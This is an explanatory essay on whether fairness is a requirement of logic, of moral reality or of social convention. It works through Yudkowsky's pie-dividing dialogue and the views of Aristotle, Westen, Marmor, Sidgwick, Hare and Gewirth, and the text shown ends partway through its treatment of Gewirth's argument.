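# Is fairness required by logic or reality, or is it a social value, and how much unfairness should one tolerate?

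## What fairness means and the questions asked about it

Fairness is a standard for how people should fare relative to one another when they divide something or use a procedure to decide who gets what. People apply it to slices of cake, wages, exam marks, trials, taxes and household chores. Some philosophers treat it as a rule of consistent reasoning, others as a moral fact that holds whatever anyone thinks, and others as a convention that lets people live together. They also disagree about whether unfairness is bad in itself and when someone should tolerate it for the sake of something better.

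Eliezer Yudkowsky's dialogue *The Bedrock of Fairness* (2008) illustrates most of these disagreements. Three people, Xannon, Yancy and Zaire, walk separately through a forest, meet in a clearing and find a blueberry pie. All three want to divide it fairly. Yancy takes that to mean three equal parts. Zaire wants half for himself and a quarter for each of the others, because he is hungry. Xannon personally favors equal parts too, but also wants to settle the dispute about fairness fairly, by giving everyone's view equal weight.

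So Xannon averages the three proposals for each person's share. Zaire proposes 1/2 for himself and the other two each propose 1/3 for him, so he gets (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/3) ÷ 3 = 7/18, or 14/36. The proposals for Xannon and for Yancy are 1/4, 1/3 and 1/3, so each gets (1/4 + 1/3 + 1/3) ÷ 3 = 11/36. Compared with equal thirds, Zaire gains 2/36 of the pie and each of the others gives up 1/36.

Zaire and Yancy both reject the averaging method. Zaire complains that it counts the equal-shares view twice because two people hold it. He thinks his own theory is a hundred times as good as Xannon's (weights of 100, 1 and 1 would give him 49.7 percent of the pie). Yancy objects that he had already considered Zaire's wish for pie when he arrived at a third, so averaging in Zaire's opinion counts that wish twice. He adds that the method rewards selfishness, and he is right, since Zaire would have received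 5/9 of the pie if he had demanded all of it. One reader replied to Yudkowsky that the others could protect themselves by matching Zaire's demands, because if each asked for half, the average would return to a third apiece.

Xannon faces a worse problem. Xannon hoped for a procedure that people could accept even when they disagreed about the result, but Zaire and Yancy think the procedure itself is unfair. Settling that dispute would take a second procedure, which they could also dispute. Yancy concludes that fairness cannot consist in agreement and must be something simple about the division, a kind of symmetry. Zaire concludes that "fair" is a word people use to get more pie. Nobody is persuaded by the end of the dialogue, though Yudkowsky favours dividing the pie into thirds.

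In *By Which It May Be Judged*, Yudkowsky returned to the pie and specified that it had appeared in unclaimed territory and that all three people had spotted it at the same moment, so nobody had a stronger claim from having baked it or found it first. He added that in more complicated cases, people who disagree about fairness may share a concept but misapply it, be wrong about the facts, or use the same word for different concepts. The quarrel over the pie could be any of these. Yancy may agree that hunger matters but not believe that Zaire is hungry, or Zaire may use "fair" to mean "according to need" while Yancy uses it to mean "the same for each".

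### Fairness and its neighbours

All three characters could accept that fairness means giving people their proper treatment relative to one another, in a division or in the procedure that leads to it. They disagree about what treatment is proper, but the definition still distinguishes fairness from several ideas that people use almost interchangeably with it.

People are equal or unequal in some particular respect, so a call for equal treatment is incomplete until someone names the respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001) sets out Aristotle's distinction between numerical equality, which gives everyone the same amount, and proportional equality, which gives people shares in proportion to how much they have of a relevant quality. If hunger is the relevant quality and Zaire is twice as hungry as each of the others, proportional equality gives him exactly the half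 he asked for, so equality by itself does not decide between him and Yancy.

Numerically equal shares can also be unfair. A commenter on Yudkowsky's dialogue asked whether it would be fair to give everyone the same amount of insulin, when only diabetics need it. In a case from *By Which It May Be Judged*, there is only enough pie to keep one of the three people alive, so all of them would die if they split it equally. Drawing lots seems fairer, even though one person gets all the pie and the other two get none.

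Justice is broader than fairness. The Institutes of Justinian, a sixth-century codification of Roman law, defined it as the constant will "to render to each his due", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* takes this as the most plausible core definition. Suppose Bill steals Alice's computer. Justice requires Bill to return it, even if Alice was richer than she deserved to be. The theft is unjust but not unfair in the sense defined above, because we can see that Bill wronged Alice without comparing her situation to anyone else's.

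When people appeal to justice, they make claims. A claim is a reason to give someone a good because the giver owes it to that person, not merely because it would be good for them to have it. *Distributive Justice* similarly describes one common sense of "justice" as what people owe each other, which includes duties to individuals and excludes impersonal duties. Much of Zaire's case depends on whether his hunger gives him a claim. If the others owe food to a hungry companion, he has a claim to the larger slice. If the pie would merely do him more good than it would do them, he has pointed out a benefit, and they may reasonably ask why they should provide it. Some philosophers hold that fairness just is the satisfaction of claims in proportion to their strength. Claims hardly arise where there is plenty for everyone, so Zaire and the others would have had nothing to discuss if the clearing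 had been full of pies. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought that nobody would ever have dreamed of justice in a state of complete abundance.

Impartiality means deciding without regard to who in particular gains or loses. Yancy imagines a society where everyone believes that men should get twice as much pie as women. An official there could apply the rule without favouring friends or relatives, and the result would still be unfair. That rule is arguably partial to men, but a rule can also produce very unequal shares without naming anyone or favouring any group. For example, giving the whole pie to whoever would enjoy it most leaves two of the three people with nothing.

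Fairness differs from kindness in that people can demand it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it this way: "We demand justice, but we beg for charity or forgiveness". If the three first cut the pie into thirds, and Xannon and Yancy then each give Zaire 1/36 of it because they feel sorry for him, they end up with 11/36, 11/36 and 14/36. Yancy refused these same shares when Xannon proposed them as a ruling. This time nobody has treated anybody unfairly, because Xannon and Yancy could have kept what they gave. Yancy would still not call the division fair, because he distinguishes a voluntary division from a fair one. Either way, a person may need to know how an unequal result came about before they can tell whether anyone has a complaint.

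### Procedures, results and comparisons

That last point is why philosophers separate procedural fairness, which concerns how people reach a division, from substantive fairness, which concerns the division itself. The American philosopher John Rawls described three ways the two can be connected. In perfect procedural justice, an independent standard defines a fair result, and the procedure guarantees it. For example, a person who cuts a cake and takes the last slice has every reason to cut evenly. In imperfect procedural justice, there is also a standard, but the procedure only makes meeting it likely. A careful trial usually, but not always, convicts the guilty and acquits the innocent. In pure procedural justice, there is no independent standard, so the result is fair only because the procedure was. A coin toss to decide which team bats first is an example, since neither team has a claim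 to bat first.

One reader of Yudkowsky's dialogue suggested a procedure for dividing the pie. Someone makes a first cut from the centre to the edge, holds the knife over it, and then slowly rotates the knife. Anyone may call "cut" at any moment and take the piece the knife has marked off, so anyone who thinks another person got too much could have called sooner. The reader admitted that the procedure fails here, since Zaire doesn't want an even cut. If he waits for the knife to reach halfway, somebody else will call at around a third. The procedure helps only people who already accept equal shares.

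Still, a procedure can matter apart from its results. A tribunal treats people badly if it doesn't hear the accused or makes people reveal humiliating facts about themselves, even if it reaches the right verdict. The social psychologists Lind and Tyler (1988), cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that people often care more about being treated fairly by an institution than about how they fare in the end.

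In 1974, the American philosopher Joel Feinberg discussed a different distinction, between comparative and noncomparative justice. Justice is comparative when what a person is due depends on other people. For example, nobody can say how large a slice of pie John should have without knowing how many others have a claim to the pie and by what principle they should share it. Justice is noncomparative when facts about John suffice. If someone has already promised him the whole pie, he can claim all of it. Punishment seems noncomparative, since what an offender deserves seems to depend on what that offender did. Samuel Scheffler has argued that desert is always noncomparative, and that it therefore suits punishment but not the distribution of resources, where each person's just share depends on facts about others. *desert holistic and individualistic* (2014) defends the opposing view that desert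 also has comparative aspects.

The two kinds of justice can conflict. Suppose five candidates deserve an academic honour about equally, but the rules allow only three awards. Honouring three of them wrongs the other two by comparison. Honouring nobody avoids this, but then all five get less than they deserve.

Fairness, as defined above, is comparative. It concerns how one person fares relative to another, not how badly either fares. Everyday speech is looser. A prisoner who calls a sentence unfair may mean that it is too harsh for the crime, or that others got less for the same crime, and only the second complaint is comparative. Zaire could try to make his case noncomparatively by saying that everyone should have enough to eat and he doesn't. But that principle doesn't settle what to do when there is too little for everyone to have enough. If several hungry people have only one such pie,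 deciding how to divide it still requires comparing what each would get.

### Four questions

Arguments about fairness often mix up four questions: what makes a division fair, whether anyone must care about fairness, whether unfairness is bad in itself, and how much it matters compared with other things.

Answers to the first question include equal shares, need, desert, prior agreement and a proper procedure. *Fairness and Philosophy* allows for several at once, including equality of sacrifice, desert, and random outcomes within a fair framework. Even if everyone accepted Yancy's view that thirds are fair, Zaire could still be indifferent. He asks in the dialogue why, if "fair" means "equal division", Yancy doesn't just say "equal division". A person can know that a move is illegal in chess and have no interest in playing. Yancy likewise needs a further argument to show that Zaire has a reason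 to do what is fair.

Such a reason might exist without unfairness being bad in itself. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post called fairness a form of social lubricant, which keeps pies from going cold while people argue over them. If the value of fairness is purely instrumental, meaning that it lies only in such effects, all three have a good reason to take a third each and start eating. But a lopsided split that caused no quarrel or other harm would not be wrong. One can also hold that unfairness is bad in itself and that a person who doesn't care about it makes no error of reasoning.

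Saying that unfairness is bad in itself also doesn't settle how bad it is. It might be trivial, or so bad that no benefit could ever offset it. Another commenter put the three in a lifeboat, where Zaire is the only one who can row and needs extra food to get them ashore. Dividing the pie equally would leave them all adrift. Someone who thinks unfairness is bad in itself can still give Zaire the bigger piece, because reaching shore matters more. Someone else might say that rowing earns him the bigger piece, so it isn't unfair. They would divide the pie the same way but disagree about what is fair, and only the person who thinks the bigger piece is unfair has to weigh that unfairness against the benefit.

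In *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle*, the legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell take the extreme position that legal policies should be judged solely by their effects on people's well-being, with no independent weight for fairness. They argue that consistently following any of the leading notions of fairness would, in some circumstances, make everyone worse off. That would violate the Pareto principle, the rule that if everyone is better off in one outcome than in another, the first is better. They mean the argument to apply to all of these notions, so they don't have to decide which is correct. If people live better under courts they regard as fair, Kaplow and Shavell can still count that benefit like any other.

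### Three senses of "required"

The claim that fairness is required has at least three meanings, and what Zaire does wrong in taking half, if anything, depends on which is meant.

If logic requires fairness, Zaire has made an error in reasoning, because he relies on a distinction between himself and the others that he cannot consistently maintain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some authors regard the rule that like cases should be treated alike as a rule of rationality, while others regard it as a moral principle. On the first view, one could in principle argue a person with no moral feelings into being fair, much as one corrects a mistake in arithmetic.

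If moral reality requires fairness, Zaire may be consistent and still mistaken, because some claims about fairness are true whatever any person or society believes. Yancy holds this view, and describes a society in which men sell women like farm animals and no one has ever thought things could be otherwise. He finds it absurd to suppose that this society is fair until someone first objects.

If society is what requires fairness, Zaire breaks a rule that the people around him maintain. Xannon leans toward this view and asks where fairness could be stored if not in human minds. The view is old. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Western Theories of Justice*, the Greek Sophist Antiphon contrasted custom (*nomos*) with nature (*physis*), assigned the laws of justice to custom, and advised obeying them when other people are watching.

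More than one of these could be true, since a society might enforce a rule that is also a moral truth. The difference between them is clearest when nobody is around to enforce a rule. Yancy says that if someone tries to murder him with no third person there to judge, he is still in the right and the murderer is in the wrong. Xannon asks what difference that makes to the universe if there is nobody to persuade. Yancy answers that being in the right permits him to resist.

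## Whether logic requires like cases to be treated alike

If Zaire makes a logical mistake when he asks for half the pie, he is probably breaking the rule that like cases should be treated alike. Philosophers call this rule formal equality because it doesn't specify which similarities count. Hardly anyone rejects it outright. Someone who admits that two people are alike in every way that matters but still gives one of them more seems to contradict himself.

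### Aristotle's proportion

Gosepath (2014), in *The Principles and the Presumption of Equality*, traces the rule to Aristotle, whose proportional equality is a more precise version of it:

A's share ÷ B's share = A's merit ÷ B's merit

"Merit" can be any quality that bears on the distribution. Suppose Anna and Ben run a market stall and make a profit of 80 coins. Anna invested 300 coins and worked 10 hours, while Ben invested 100 coins and worked 30 hours. If investment counts, the ratio is 3 to 1, so Anna gets 60 coins and Ben gets 20. If hours count, Ben gets 60 and Anna gets 20. If only being a partner counts, their merits are equal and each gets 40. Gosepath notes that equal shares are the special case of the formula in which people are equal in the relevant respect.

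Greenwood (1998) argues that Aristotle's theory of just shares makes sense only as a theory of proportion, though readers have often complained about its mathematics. Once Anna and Ben agree that investment is what matters, the mathematics rules out a split of 50 and 30. But all three divisions above satisfy the formula, so it cannot settle their quarrel over which one to adopt.

### Westen's argument that the rule is empty

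In 1982 the American legal scholar Peter Westen argued in *The Empty Idea of Equality* that the rule has lasted for thousands of years because it has no content. His argument runs as follows:

1. No two people are alike in every respect. If "like" meant alike in every respect, the rule would apply to nobody.
2. Any two people are alike in some respect. If "like" meant that, we would have to treat everybody the same.
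3. So "like" must mean alike in the respects that matter morally for the treatment in question.
4. Nobody can discover which respects those are just by examining the people. It takes a moral standard that specifies who should get what.
5. Two people are then alike, in the sense the rule needs, when the standard prescribes the same treatment for both. So the rule comes down to this: where a standard prescribes the same treatment for two people, give them both that treatment.

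The last step is circular. Anyone who has the standard already knows what to do, and anyone who lacks it can't use the rule.

*Foolish Consistency* (Peters, 1996), an article on why courts follow their own past decisions, illustrates the argument with a law under which people may practise as lawyers if and only if they pass the bar exam. If two candidates pass, each may practise because of their own result. We can work this out for one of them without knowing that the other exists. Comparing them afterwards shows that the law treats them alike, but the comparison gives neither of them a new right.

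Westen also thought the language of equality led people into confusion and errors of logic, and he wanted lawyers and philosophers to give it up.

### The replies

Chemerinsky's *In Defense of Equality* (1983) replies that Westen proved only the obvious point that equality is not sufficient by itself. He considers it still necessary because we have no other concept for recognizing that it matters when people are treated differently. One of his examples is an 1886 US Supreme Court case about a San Francisco ordinance on laundry permits. The ordinance did not mention race, but officials refused a permit to every Chinese applicant and granted one to 79 of 80 white applicants.

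Peters thinks Westen can explain what was wrong here. The officials refused people permits for being Chinese, which has nothing to do with running a laundry. That would have been unjust even to a single applicant with no one to compare him to. This seems right, although the 79 permits were needed as evidence, since without that comparison nobody could have shown what the officials were doing.

Some examples fit Westen's view well. Waldron (1991), in *The Substance of Equality*, imagines police who break up black citizens' demonstrations but not white citizens'. The black demonstrators want to exercise their right to assemble, so a ban on everyone's demonstrations would not satisfy them. Westen himself borrowed an example from the philosopher William Frankena, in which a ruler boils his subjects in oil and then jumps in too, which is unjust even though everyone is treated the same.

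Voting is a harder case for Westen. Chemerinsky imagines an Illinois law that gives residents of Chicago one vote for governor and everyone else in the state two. A Chicagoan cannot state the complaint without mentioning other people, because one vote is neither many nor few until we know how many the others have. Westen accepts that some standards are comparative in this way. But a comparative standard need not mention equality. Waldron's example is the principle that people's votes should be weighted by their rationality. Under this principle, votes are equal only if everyone is equally rational, so equality is a possible result of the principle and not part of it.

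Anthony D'Amato (1983), in *Is Equality a Totally Empty Idea?*, tried to disprove Westen's thesis with a single counterexample from his constitutional law classes. One would be enough because Westen had presented the thesis as a matter of strict logic. Kent Greenawalt, another legal scholar, also relied on examples, and Peters thinks both men's examples fail in the same way as the laundry case.

Part of this dispute is about labels. "Parents should treat their children equally" and "race should make no difference to who gets a job" both have plenty of content. Westen can accept both, but he would class them as moral standards, which formal equality needs for its content. Chemerinsky complained that this merely hides equality under another name. Perhaps it does, but the content still comes from a moral view about children or race, and someone who rejected that view would not be making a mistake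 in logic. Westen (1983) replied to his critics in *The Meaning of Equality in Law, Science, Math, and Morals*, where he maintained that equality is empty by its very meaning.

Steven Burton (1982), in *Comment on "Empty Ideas"*, argued that legal rules are as empty as equality by Westen's test. The US Constitution forbids laws abridging "the freedom of speech". Suppose one state makes it a crime to hang the Governor in effigy, and another makes it a crime to hang the Governor. Both acts express an opinion of the Governor, and the word "speech" doesn't distinguish them. Burton thinks we find the cases easy because we compare them with clear ones: an indignant lecture is protected, killing one's spouse is not, and hanging an effigy is more like the lecture. Judges could adopt a second rule for applying the first, such as following the intentions of the people who wrote it, but they would then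 have to interpret that rule too, and so on without end.

A rule that uses numbers may still need interpretation. If a law makes a will valid when two people witness it, a will with three witnesses is probably valid too, because we read "two" as "at least two" given what witnesses are for.

Burton concludes that Westen's method proves too much, because if it eliminated equality, it would also eliminate rules and leave lawyers with nothing to argue with. This is a good reply to Westen's proposal to stop talking about equality, but it gives much less support to the idea that logic requires fairness. Burton agrees that judgments of likeness depend on values from outside the rule, and he denies that judges can deduce those judgments. On his account, a judge who saw no difference between the effigy and the real hanging would show terrible judgment but would not break a law of logic.

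### When the reasons leave a decision open

Peters suspects that defenders of equality really have a stronger rule in mind, under which one person's having received a certain treatment is itself a reason to give the same treatment to anyone in the same situation. This rule is not circular. It can be tested only in cases where the other relevant reasons don't already lead to the same treatment for both people.

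Marmor (2004), in *Should Like Cases Be Treated Alike?*, considers decisions that the relevant reasons don't fully settle. Suppose any sentence from 8 to 12 years would be proportionate for a certain armed robbery, and there is no particular reason to choose one length over another. One robber is sentenced to 10 years, and another is later sentenced to 12 for a crime that is the same in all relevant respects.

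Neither sentence is wrong by itself. According to Marmor, no one has been incoherent either, because coherence requires courts to apply reasons consistently, and here the reasons allowed both sentences. Still, the robber sentenced to 12 years will spend two more years in prison than the other, and it is natural for him to ask why.

Marmor considers the argument that uniform sentences would reassure defendants that the judge was not prejudiced against them, and would be a public sign that the law treats them as equals. He gives this some weight but not much, because a prejudiced judge can nearly always find some difference between two cases. Published reasons and a right of appeal probably protect people better.

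Another possible benefit is predictability, since people rely on past rulings when they make plans. But it is not clear that anyone is entitled to expect courts to follow earlier decisions unless courts already have a practice of doing so. Marmor also doubts that robbers need to know their exact sentence in advance, since a punishment is not a tax on robbery that people may choose to pay. In other areas of law, uniformity can do harm. If a court must choose between economic efficiency and environmental protection, and neither is the better choice, letting a later court choose differently may be the only way to learn how each works out. Marmor ends without a general answer.

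Nearly all the considerations he weighs are about the effects of uniform decisions. The robber's complaint is simply that someone else did the same thing and got less. He can't say that 12 years is too long, so the comparison is all he has. His case therefore tests comparative unfairness more purely than the laundry permits, where the officials' reason was bad on its own. Many people will feel that the robber has a point, but Marmor thinks fairness is not a concern as long as the punishment stays within the permissible range. Whoever is right, different prison sentences for the same crime do not contradict each other, so this is a disagreement about morality.

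### Repeating a mistake

The stronger rule has odder results when the earlier decision was wrong. Suppose Carl and Dora are equally guilty of the same offence, for which the right sentence is 6 months, but the court gives Carl 12. Under the stronger rule, Carl's sentence is a reason to give Dora 12 months too.

Under Westen's version of the rule, Carl's 12 months are no reason to give Dora 12. The correct sentence for both is 6 months, so the court made an error with Carl and should not make another with Dora. Releasing Carl early, if possible, would also make the sentences equal. Under the stronger rule, Carl's sentence is a reason to give Dora 12 months, although other considerations might outweigh it.

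Peters's own examples involve mistakes in someone's favour, where the case for consistency is more intuitive. In one, a clerical error lets a candidate who failed the bar exam become a lawyer, while another candidate with the same score is rejected. In another, a sexist judge lets a woman go ahead with a bad legal claim because he finds her attractive, and a later judge dismisses an identical claim by a man. The rejected candidate and the man both got what they should have got, yet people may feel that both were wronged.

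Peters offers two explanations of this feeling that don't involve equality. People may worry about the effects of inconsistent decisions, such as a loss of confidence in the courts. Or they may have noticed an injustice because of the contrast, but attached it to the wrong person. In the bar exam case, the mistake was letting the other candidate in.

He then argues that the stronger rule is defective in itself. Applied to Carl and Dora, his first argument is that a 12-month sentence would treat Dora like Carl but unlike everyone who received the sentence they deserved, so equality counts both for and against that sentence. The rule also makes Dora's punishment depend on the order of cases. If the court had heard her case before Carl's, nobody would have suggested more than 6 months. Finally, the rule spreads the original error. If the judge gave Carl 12 months because he disliked Carl's accent,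 Dora would spend an extra 6 months in prison because of Carl's accent.

The point about the accent seems to me the kind of consideration that should settle Dora's case, but the charge of self-conflict is weaker.

A principle can give reasons on both sides of a case without contradicting itself, and most moral principles do so at some point. Peters also defines justice from the outset so that equality is not part of it, so it is less surprising that he finds the two in conflict.

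The example stipulates that 6 months was right, but a real judge only believes that it was, and the judge who sentenced Carl believed otherwise. Perry (2023), in *Precedent and Fairness*, uses this kind of uncertainty to defend following past decisions. He claims that fairness favours treating like cases alike if that means treating them correctly, and that a court is generally as likely to be right now as it was before. Suppose one of the two judges is right, and each is equally likely to be. If Dora's judge departs from the earlier sentence, exactly one of the two offenders gets the right sentence. If Dora's judge follows it, either both sentences are right or both are wrong, with equal probability. The average is one right sentence either way, so even a slight preference for treating both offenders correctly is enough to favour following. This gives judges a reason to be modest about their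 own views, but not a reason to repeat a known mistake.

### A rule that decides too much

Many scholars have sided with Westen. Schauer, in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, calls the maxim largely useless without some substantive criterion of likeness. Johnson and Jordan (2025), in *Should Like Cases be Decided Alike?*, nearly make the opposite complaint. They state formal equality mathematically and derive from it both Aristotle's proportionality and the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's principle of integrity, which holds that the law should treat everyone according to a single coherent set of principles. The rule therefore has content, but Johnson and Jordan find that it decides far more cases than we would want, and in ways that most philosophers and legal theorists would find untenable.

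An earlier working paper by Johnson (2018) lists metric spaces among its keywords. A metric space is a set with a distance between any two of its members, so it can express how alike two cases are, not only whether they are identical. A simple illustration, not taken from either paper, shows how much this can matter.

Suppose every offence has a number for its seriousness and every sentence a length in months. On a weak reading of the rule, equally serious offences must get equal sentences. Almost any list of sentences passes this test, including one that punishes shoplifting more than murder. On a strong reading, equal differences in seriousness must also bring equal differences in sentence. If we also assume that an offence of zero seriousness gets no punishment and that a more serious offence never gets a shorter sentence, then sentences must be proportional to seriousness, as in Aristotle's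 formula. For example, if an offence of seriousness 1 gets 6 months, an offence of seriousness 2 must get 12, and one of seriousness *n* must get 6*n*.

A single decision also fixes the punishment for every possible offence. If we measure the seriousness of a theft by the amount stolen, and a thief who takes 100 coins gets 6 months, then a thief who takes a million coins must get 5,000 years.

The rule can look empty to one scholar and tyrannical to another, depending on how much they build into "like". Johnson concluded in a working paper that the rule is always either unhelpful or pernicious, and the two readings in the illustration fit that description fairly well. Logic alone also doesn't require the strong reading. A judge who thinks that each extra coin stolen should add less to the sentence than the one before may be right or wrong about punishment, but she does not contradict herself.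 Even the strong reading doesn't require her to measure seriousness by the number of coins.

### Starting from equal shares

Yancy might try a different rule, the presumption of equality, under which shares should be equal unless someone gives a relevant reason for a difference. This puts the burden of proof on Zaire. Gosepath, who defends the presumption, compares it to the presumption of innocence in a criminal trial. His main example is a parent dividing a cake among children who all want as much as possible. If no child can give a convincing reason for a bigger slice, the parent should cut equal slices.

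Gosepath shows that this doesn't follow from formal equality, which applies only once we know that two cases are alike. Not having found a relevant difference between Zaire and Yancy doesn't show that they are alike, since we may not have found a relevant likeness either. When we have no reason to favor either of them, we could, without contradiction, treat every division as equally acceptable, draw lots, or leave things with whoever has them now, instead of treating them equally.

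Gosepath therefore gives the presumption a moral foundation. He holds that justice requires adequate and impartial consideration of everyone's claims, and that a norm is justified only if free and equal people could rationally agree to it. Whoever gets less under an unequal division can demand a reason. By assumption there isn't one, so the division is arbitrary and only equal shares can be justified. He also rejects a lottery, unless the people concerned have agreed to one, because the loser can ask why chance should leave him with less.

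The step about lotteries is open to doubt, because the loser did have the same chance as everyone else, and some people would accept that as a reason. The presumption also can't be applied until someone decides what to equalise. Suppose an adult needs 2,500 calories a day, a child needs 1,500, and they have 4,000 between them. Equal amounts of food would leave the adult 500 short and the child with 500 to spare. Gosepath himself regards unequal amounts as the way to meet their equal claim to adequate nutrition, but that depends on first deciding that need is what matters here.

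Gosepath acknowledges that his argument depends on a substantive moral view. Zaire could reject it by denying that he owes the others a justification. That would be arrogant and, if Gosepath is right, a moral error, but it would not be a contradiction. Waldron makes a related point against Westen. Even if the word "equality" adds nothing once we have a standard, we still need grounds for choosing one standard over another. The equal worth of human beings is often the ground we use, which makes equality important as a moral principle rather than a rule of logic.

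### Consistent and unfair

In Yancy's imagined society, men get twice as much pie as women, so if two men and a woman share a pie cut into five slices, each man gets two and the woman gets one. This division satisfies Aristotle's formula, with sex in place of merit. An official could always apply the rule without contradicting himself. To object to it, one has to say that sex is not a good reason for giving people more pie, and logic cannot supply that premise.

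If the official accepts the rule and then gives his brother three slices, his conduct is inconsistent with his own standard. But he can change the standard to "two slices for men, three for my brother", and his conduct is then consistent but no fairer.

Zaire is in much the same position. If he says that the hungriest person should get half, he must let Xannon have half when Xannon is hungriest. But if he says only that Zaire should get half, he can refuse Xannon without contradicting himself. To show that he is being irrational, one would have to show that reason commits him to universalizability, meaning that he must judge all cases with the same general features in the same way, whoever is in them.

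## Whether a rational agent must be fair

Suppose Zaire admits that equal thirds would be fair and that his hunger gives him no claim to more, but takes half the pie anyway because he wants it. He understands fairness as well as Yancy does but doesn't care about it. Yancy can call him selfish, but it is harder to say whether Zaire has made a mistake in reasoning.

In philosophy, an amoralist is someone who understands moral judgements but doesn't make any. Philosophers have tried to argue amoralists into morality by starting from a self-evident axiom, the meaning of "ought", the mere fact of acting for a purpose, or self-interest.

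### Sidgwick's axiom of justice

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the philosopher Henry Sidgwick looked for moral principles as evident as the axioms of mathematics. Most familiar maxims failed his test. He thought "I ought to keep my promises" might be true but needed an argument. He considered the Golden Rule, "Do to others as you would have them do to you", badly stated, because someone might want help in doing wrong and be willing to help in return.

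He replaced it with an axiom of justice: if it would be wrong for B to treat A in a certain way, it cannot be right for A to treat B that way merely because they are two different people. Someone must be able to point to a difference in their natures or circumstances that is a reasonable ground for treating them differently.

This axiom goes a little further than formal equality, because it rules out being a particular person as a reason for special treatment. Zaire cannot justify taking half the pie by saying that he is Zaire. He can still point to his hunger, and the axiom doesn't settle whether hunger is a good enough reason. Sidgwick admitted that the axiom only puts the burden of proof on a person who treats others in a way he would complain about if it were done to him. He also thought that it was as much a part of utilitarianism as of any rival system, so it can't settle whether to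 divide the pie equally or give it to whoever would enjoy it most.

The amoralist can avoid the axiom more easily. The axiom is about what is right, and Zaire has said only that he wants half, not that taking half is right.

Sidgwick recognized this problem when he discussed egoists, who aim only at their own happiness. He answered them with a second axiom, that from the point of view of the universe one person's good matters no more than anyone else's. An egoist who says that his happiness is good from that point of view, perhaps because nature designed him to seek it, then has to explain why equal happiness in someone else is worth less. But if he says only that his own happiness is his ultimate end, Sidgwick saw no way to argue him out of it. People really are separate, and Sidgwick didn't see how anyone could prove that this fact shouldn't determine what a person ultimately aims at.

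G. E. Moore called this conclusion absurd in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). He complained that Sidgwick never explained what it means for something to be all-important "for him". In Moore's view, if it is good that Zaire gets the pie, then everyone has as much reason as Zaire to see that he gets it. But Zaire can say that he has a reason to get the pie without saying that it is good that he gets it. He can also accept that Yancy has a reason to stop him, just as two runners each have a reason to win the same race.

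Sidgwick's own reply is harder on the egoist. If an egoist may ask why he should give up his happiness for someone else's, we may ask him why he should give up a pleasure today for a greater one in ten years. If the self is only a series of connected experiences, as Hume thought, it is unclear why one part of the series should care more about another part than about a different series. This removes the egoist's excuse for treating his position as the obvious starting point, but it doesn't force him to care about other people. He could instead care only about the present.

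Sidgwick never reconciled duty to others with self-interest. He accepted that he ought to count other people's good equally with his own, but he also held that it was irrational to sacrifice his own happiness. He thought morality would be completely rational only if someone could show that duty and self-interest never conflict.

### Hare and the reversal of roles

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare examined what people commit themselves to when they use moral words. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, he thought moral judgements were essentially prescriptive and universalizable. They are prescriptive in that anyone who sincerely agrees that a person ought to do something wants that person to do it. Because they are also universalizable, the speaker must make the same judgement if the people in the case swap roles.

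In Hare's example, A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law allows creditors to put their debtors in prison. If B says "I will put A in prison", we have no logical objection. But if he says "I ought to put A in prison", he accepts a principle under which C ought to put him in prison too. Since moral judgements are prescriptive, he must then want C to do it. He probably doesn't, so he has to give up his judgement about A. The argument also works if B has no debts, because he must still want the principle to apply in the imaginary case where he is the debtor.

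That last point closes a loophole in Sidgwick's axiom. Zaire could propose that the largest slice go to whoever came into the clearing from the north wearing a green coat. The rule doesn't name anyone, but the description picks him out. Under Hare's test, he must also want the rule to apply when Xannon is the one in the green coat, and he is unlikely to want that sincerely.

Some people with terrible principles might pass the test. B may believe so strongly that debtors deserve to suffer that he is willing to go to prison himself. Hare called such a person a fanatic, and admitted in *Freedom and Reason* (1963) that the argument couldn't refute the fanatic's position.

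He later tried to close this gap, most fully in *Moral Thinking* (1981). To decide what everyone ought to do, B must imagine being in each person's position. Hare held that fully imagining this means giving each person's preferences the weight they would have if they were B's own. He treated an ideal, such as the punishment of debtors, as one more preference. Suppose B wants to see three debtors in prison with a strength of 10, and each debtor wants to stay free with a strength of 8. The debtors' preferences total 24 against B's 10, so B cannot rationally say that they ought to go to prison. Only an extraordinarily strong ideal could outweigh the debtors' preferences, which Hare thought possible but improbable.

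The weak step in Hare's argument is the move from imagining a preference to sharing it. If I were Napoleon, I would have wanted to win at Waterloo. Hare thought that in saying "if I were Napoleon" I already endorse Napoleon's wishes for that imaginary case, at least to some extent. But a person could vividly imagine being Napoleon and still want men like him to lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether logic, as opposed to ordinary human sympathy, could determine someone's attitude here.

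Even if the step is sound, it leads to a form of utilitarianism that aims to satisfy people's preferences as much as possible. That aim is impartial but may not be fair, like the rule of giving the whole pie to whoever would enjoy it most.

The amoralist escapes more simply, by never saying "ought". Hare accepted that anyone can avoid the constraints of morality by making no moral judgements. If B does this and C comes to take him to prison, B can plead, bargain or run, but he can't sincerely say that C is treating him unfairly. Most people would find it very hard to give up that kind of complaint. B could still make it insincerely if he thought it would influence C, which is how Zaire thought everyone used the word "fair".

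### Gewirth's argument from action

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth thought that no one could really decline to make moral judgements. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), he argued that anyone who acts must claim certain rights and must then grant the same rights to everyone else.

The rights are to freedom and well-being. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* explains freedom as control over one's behaviour through one's own informed and unforced choices. Well-being covers the abilities and conditions that people generally need to act successfully, including life, health, food, safety from theft, and education. The argument runs as follows, with each step stated from the point of view of the person acting:

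1. I act for some purpose.
2. I regard this purpose as good, at least in the sense that I think it worth achieving.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose, so I must regard them as necessary goods.
4. Therefore, I must have freedom and well-being.
5. Therefore, other people ought at least not to interfere with my freedom and well-being.
6. Therefore, I have a right to freedom and well-being.
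7. The sufficient reason why I have this right is that I am an agent with purposes.
8. Therefore, all agents with purposes have a right to freedom and well-being.

A burglar, for example, thinks that other people's silver is worth having. If the argument works, he must claim a right to the freedom and well-being he needs to pursue it, and he must then admit that the owners have the same right. The argument is meant to prove only that any agent who denies these rights contradicts himself, not that anyone has them.

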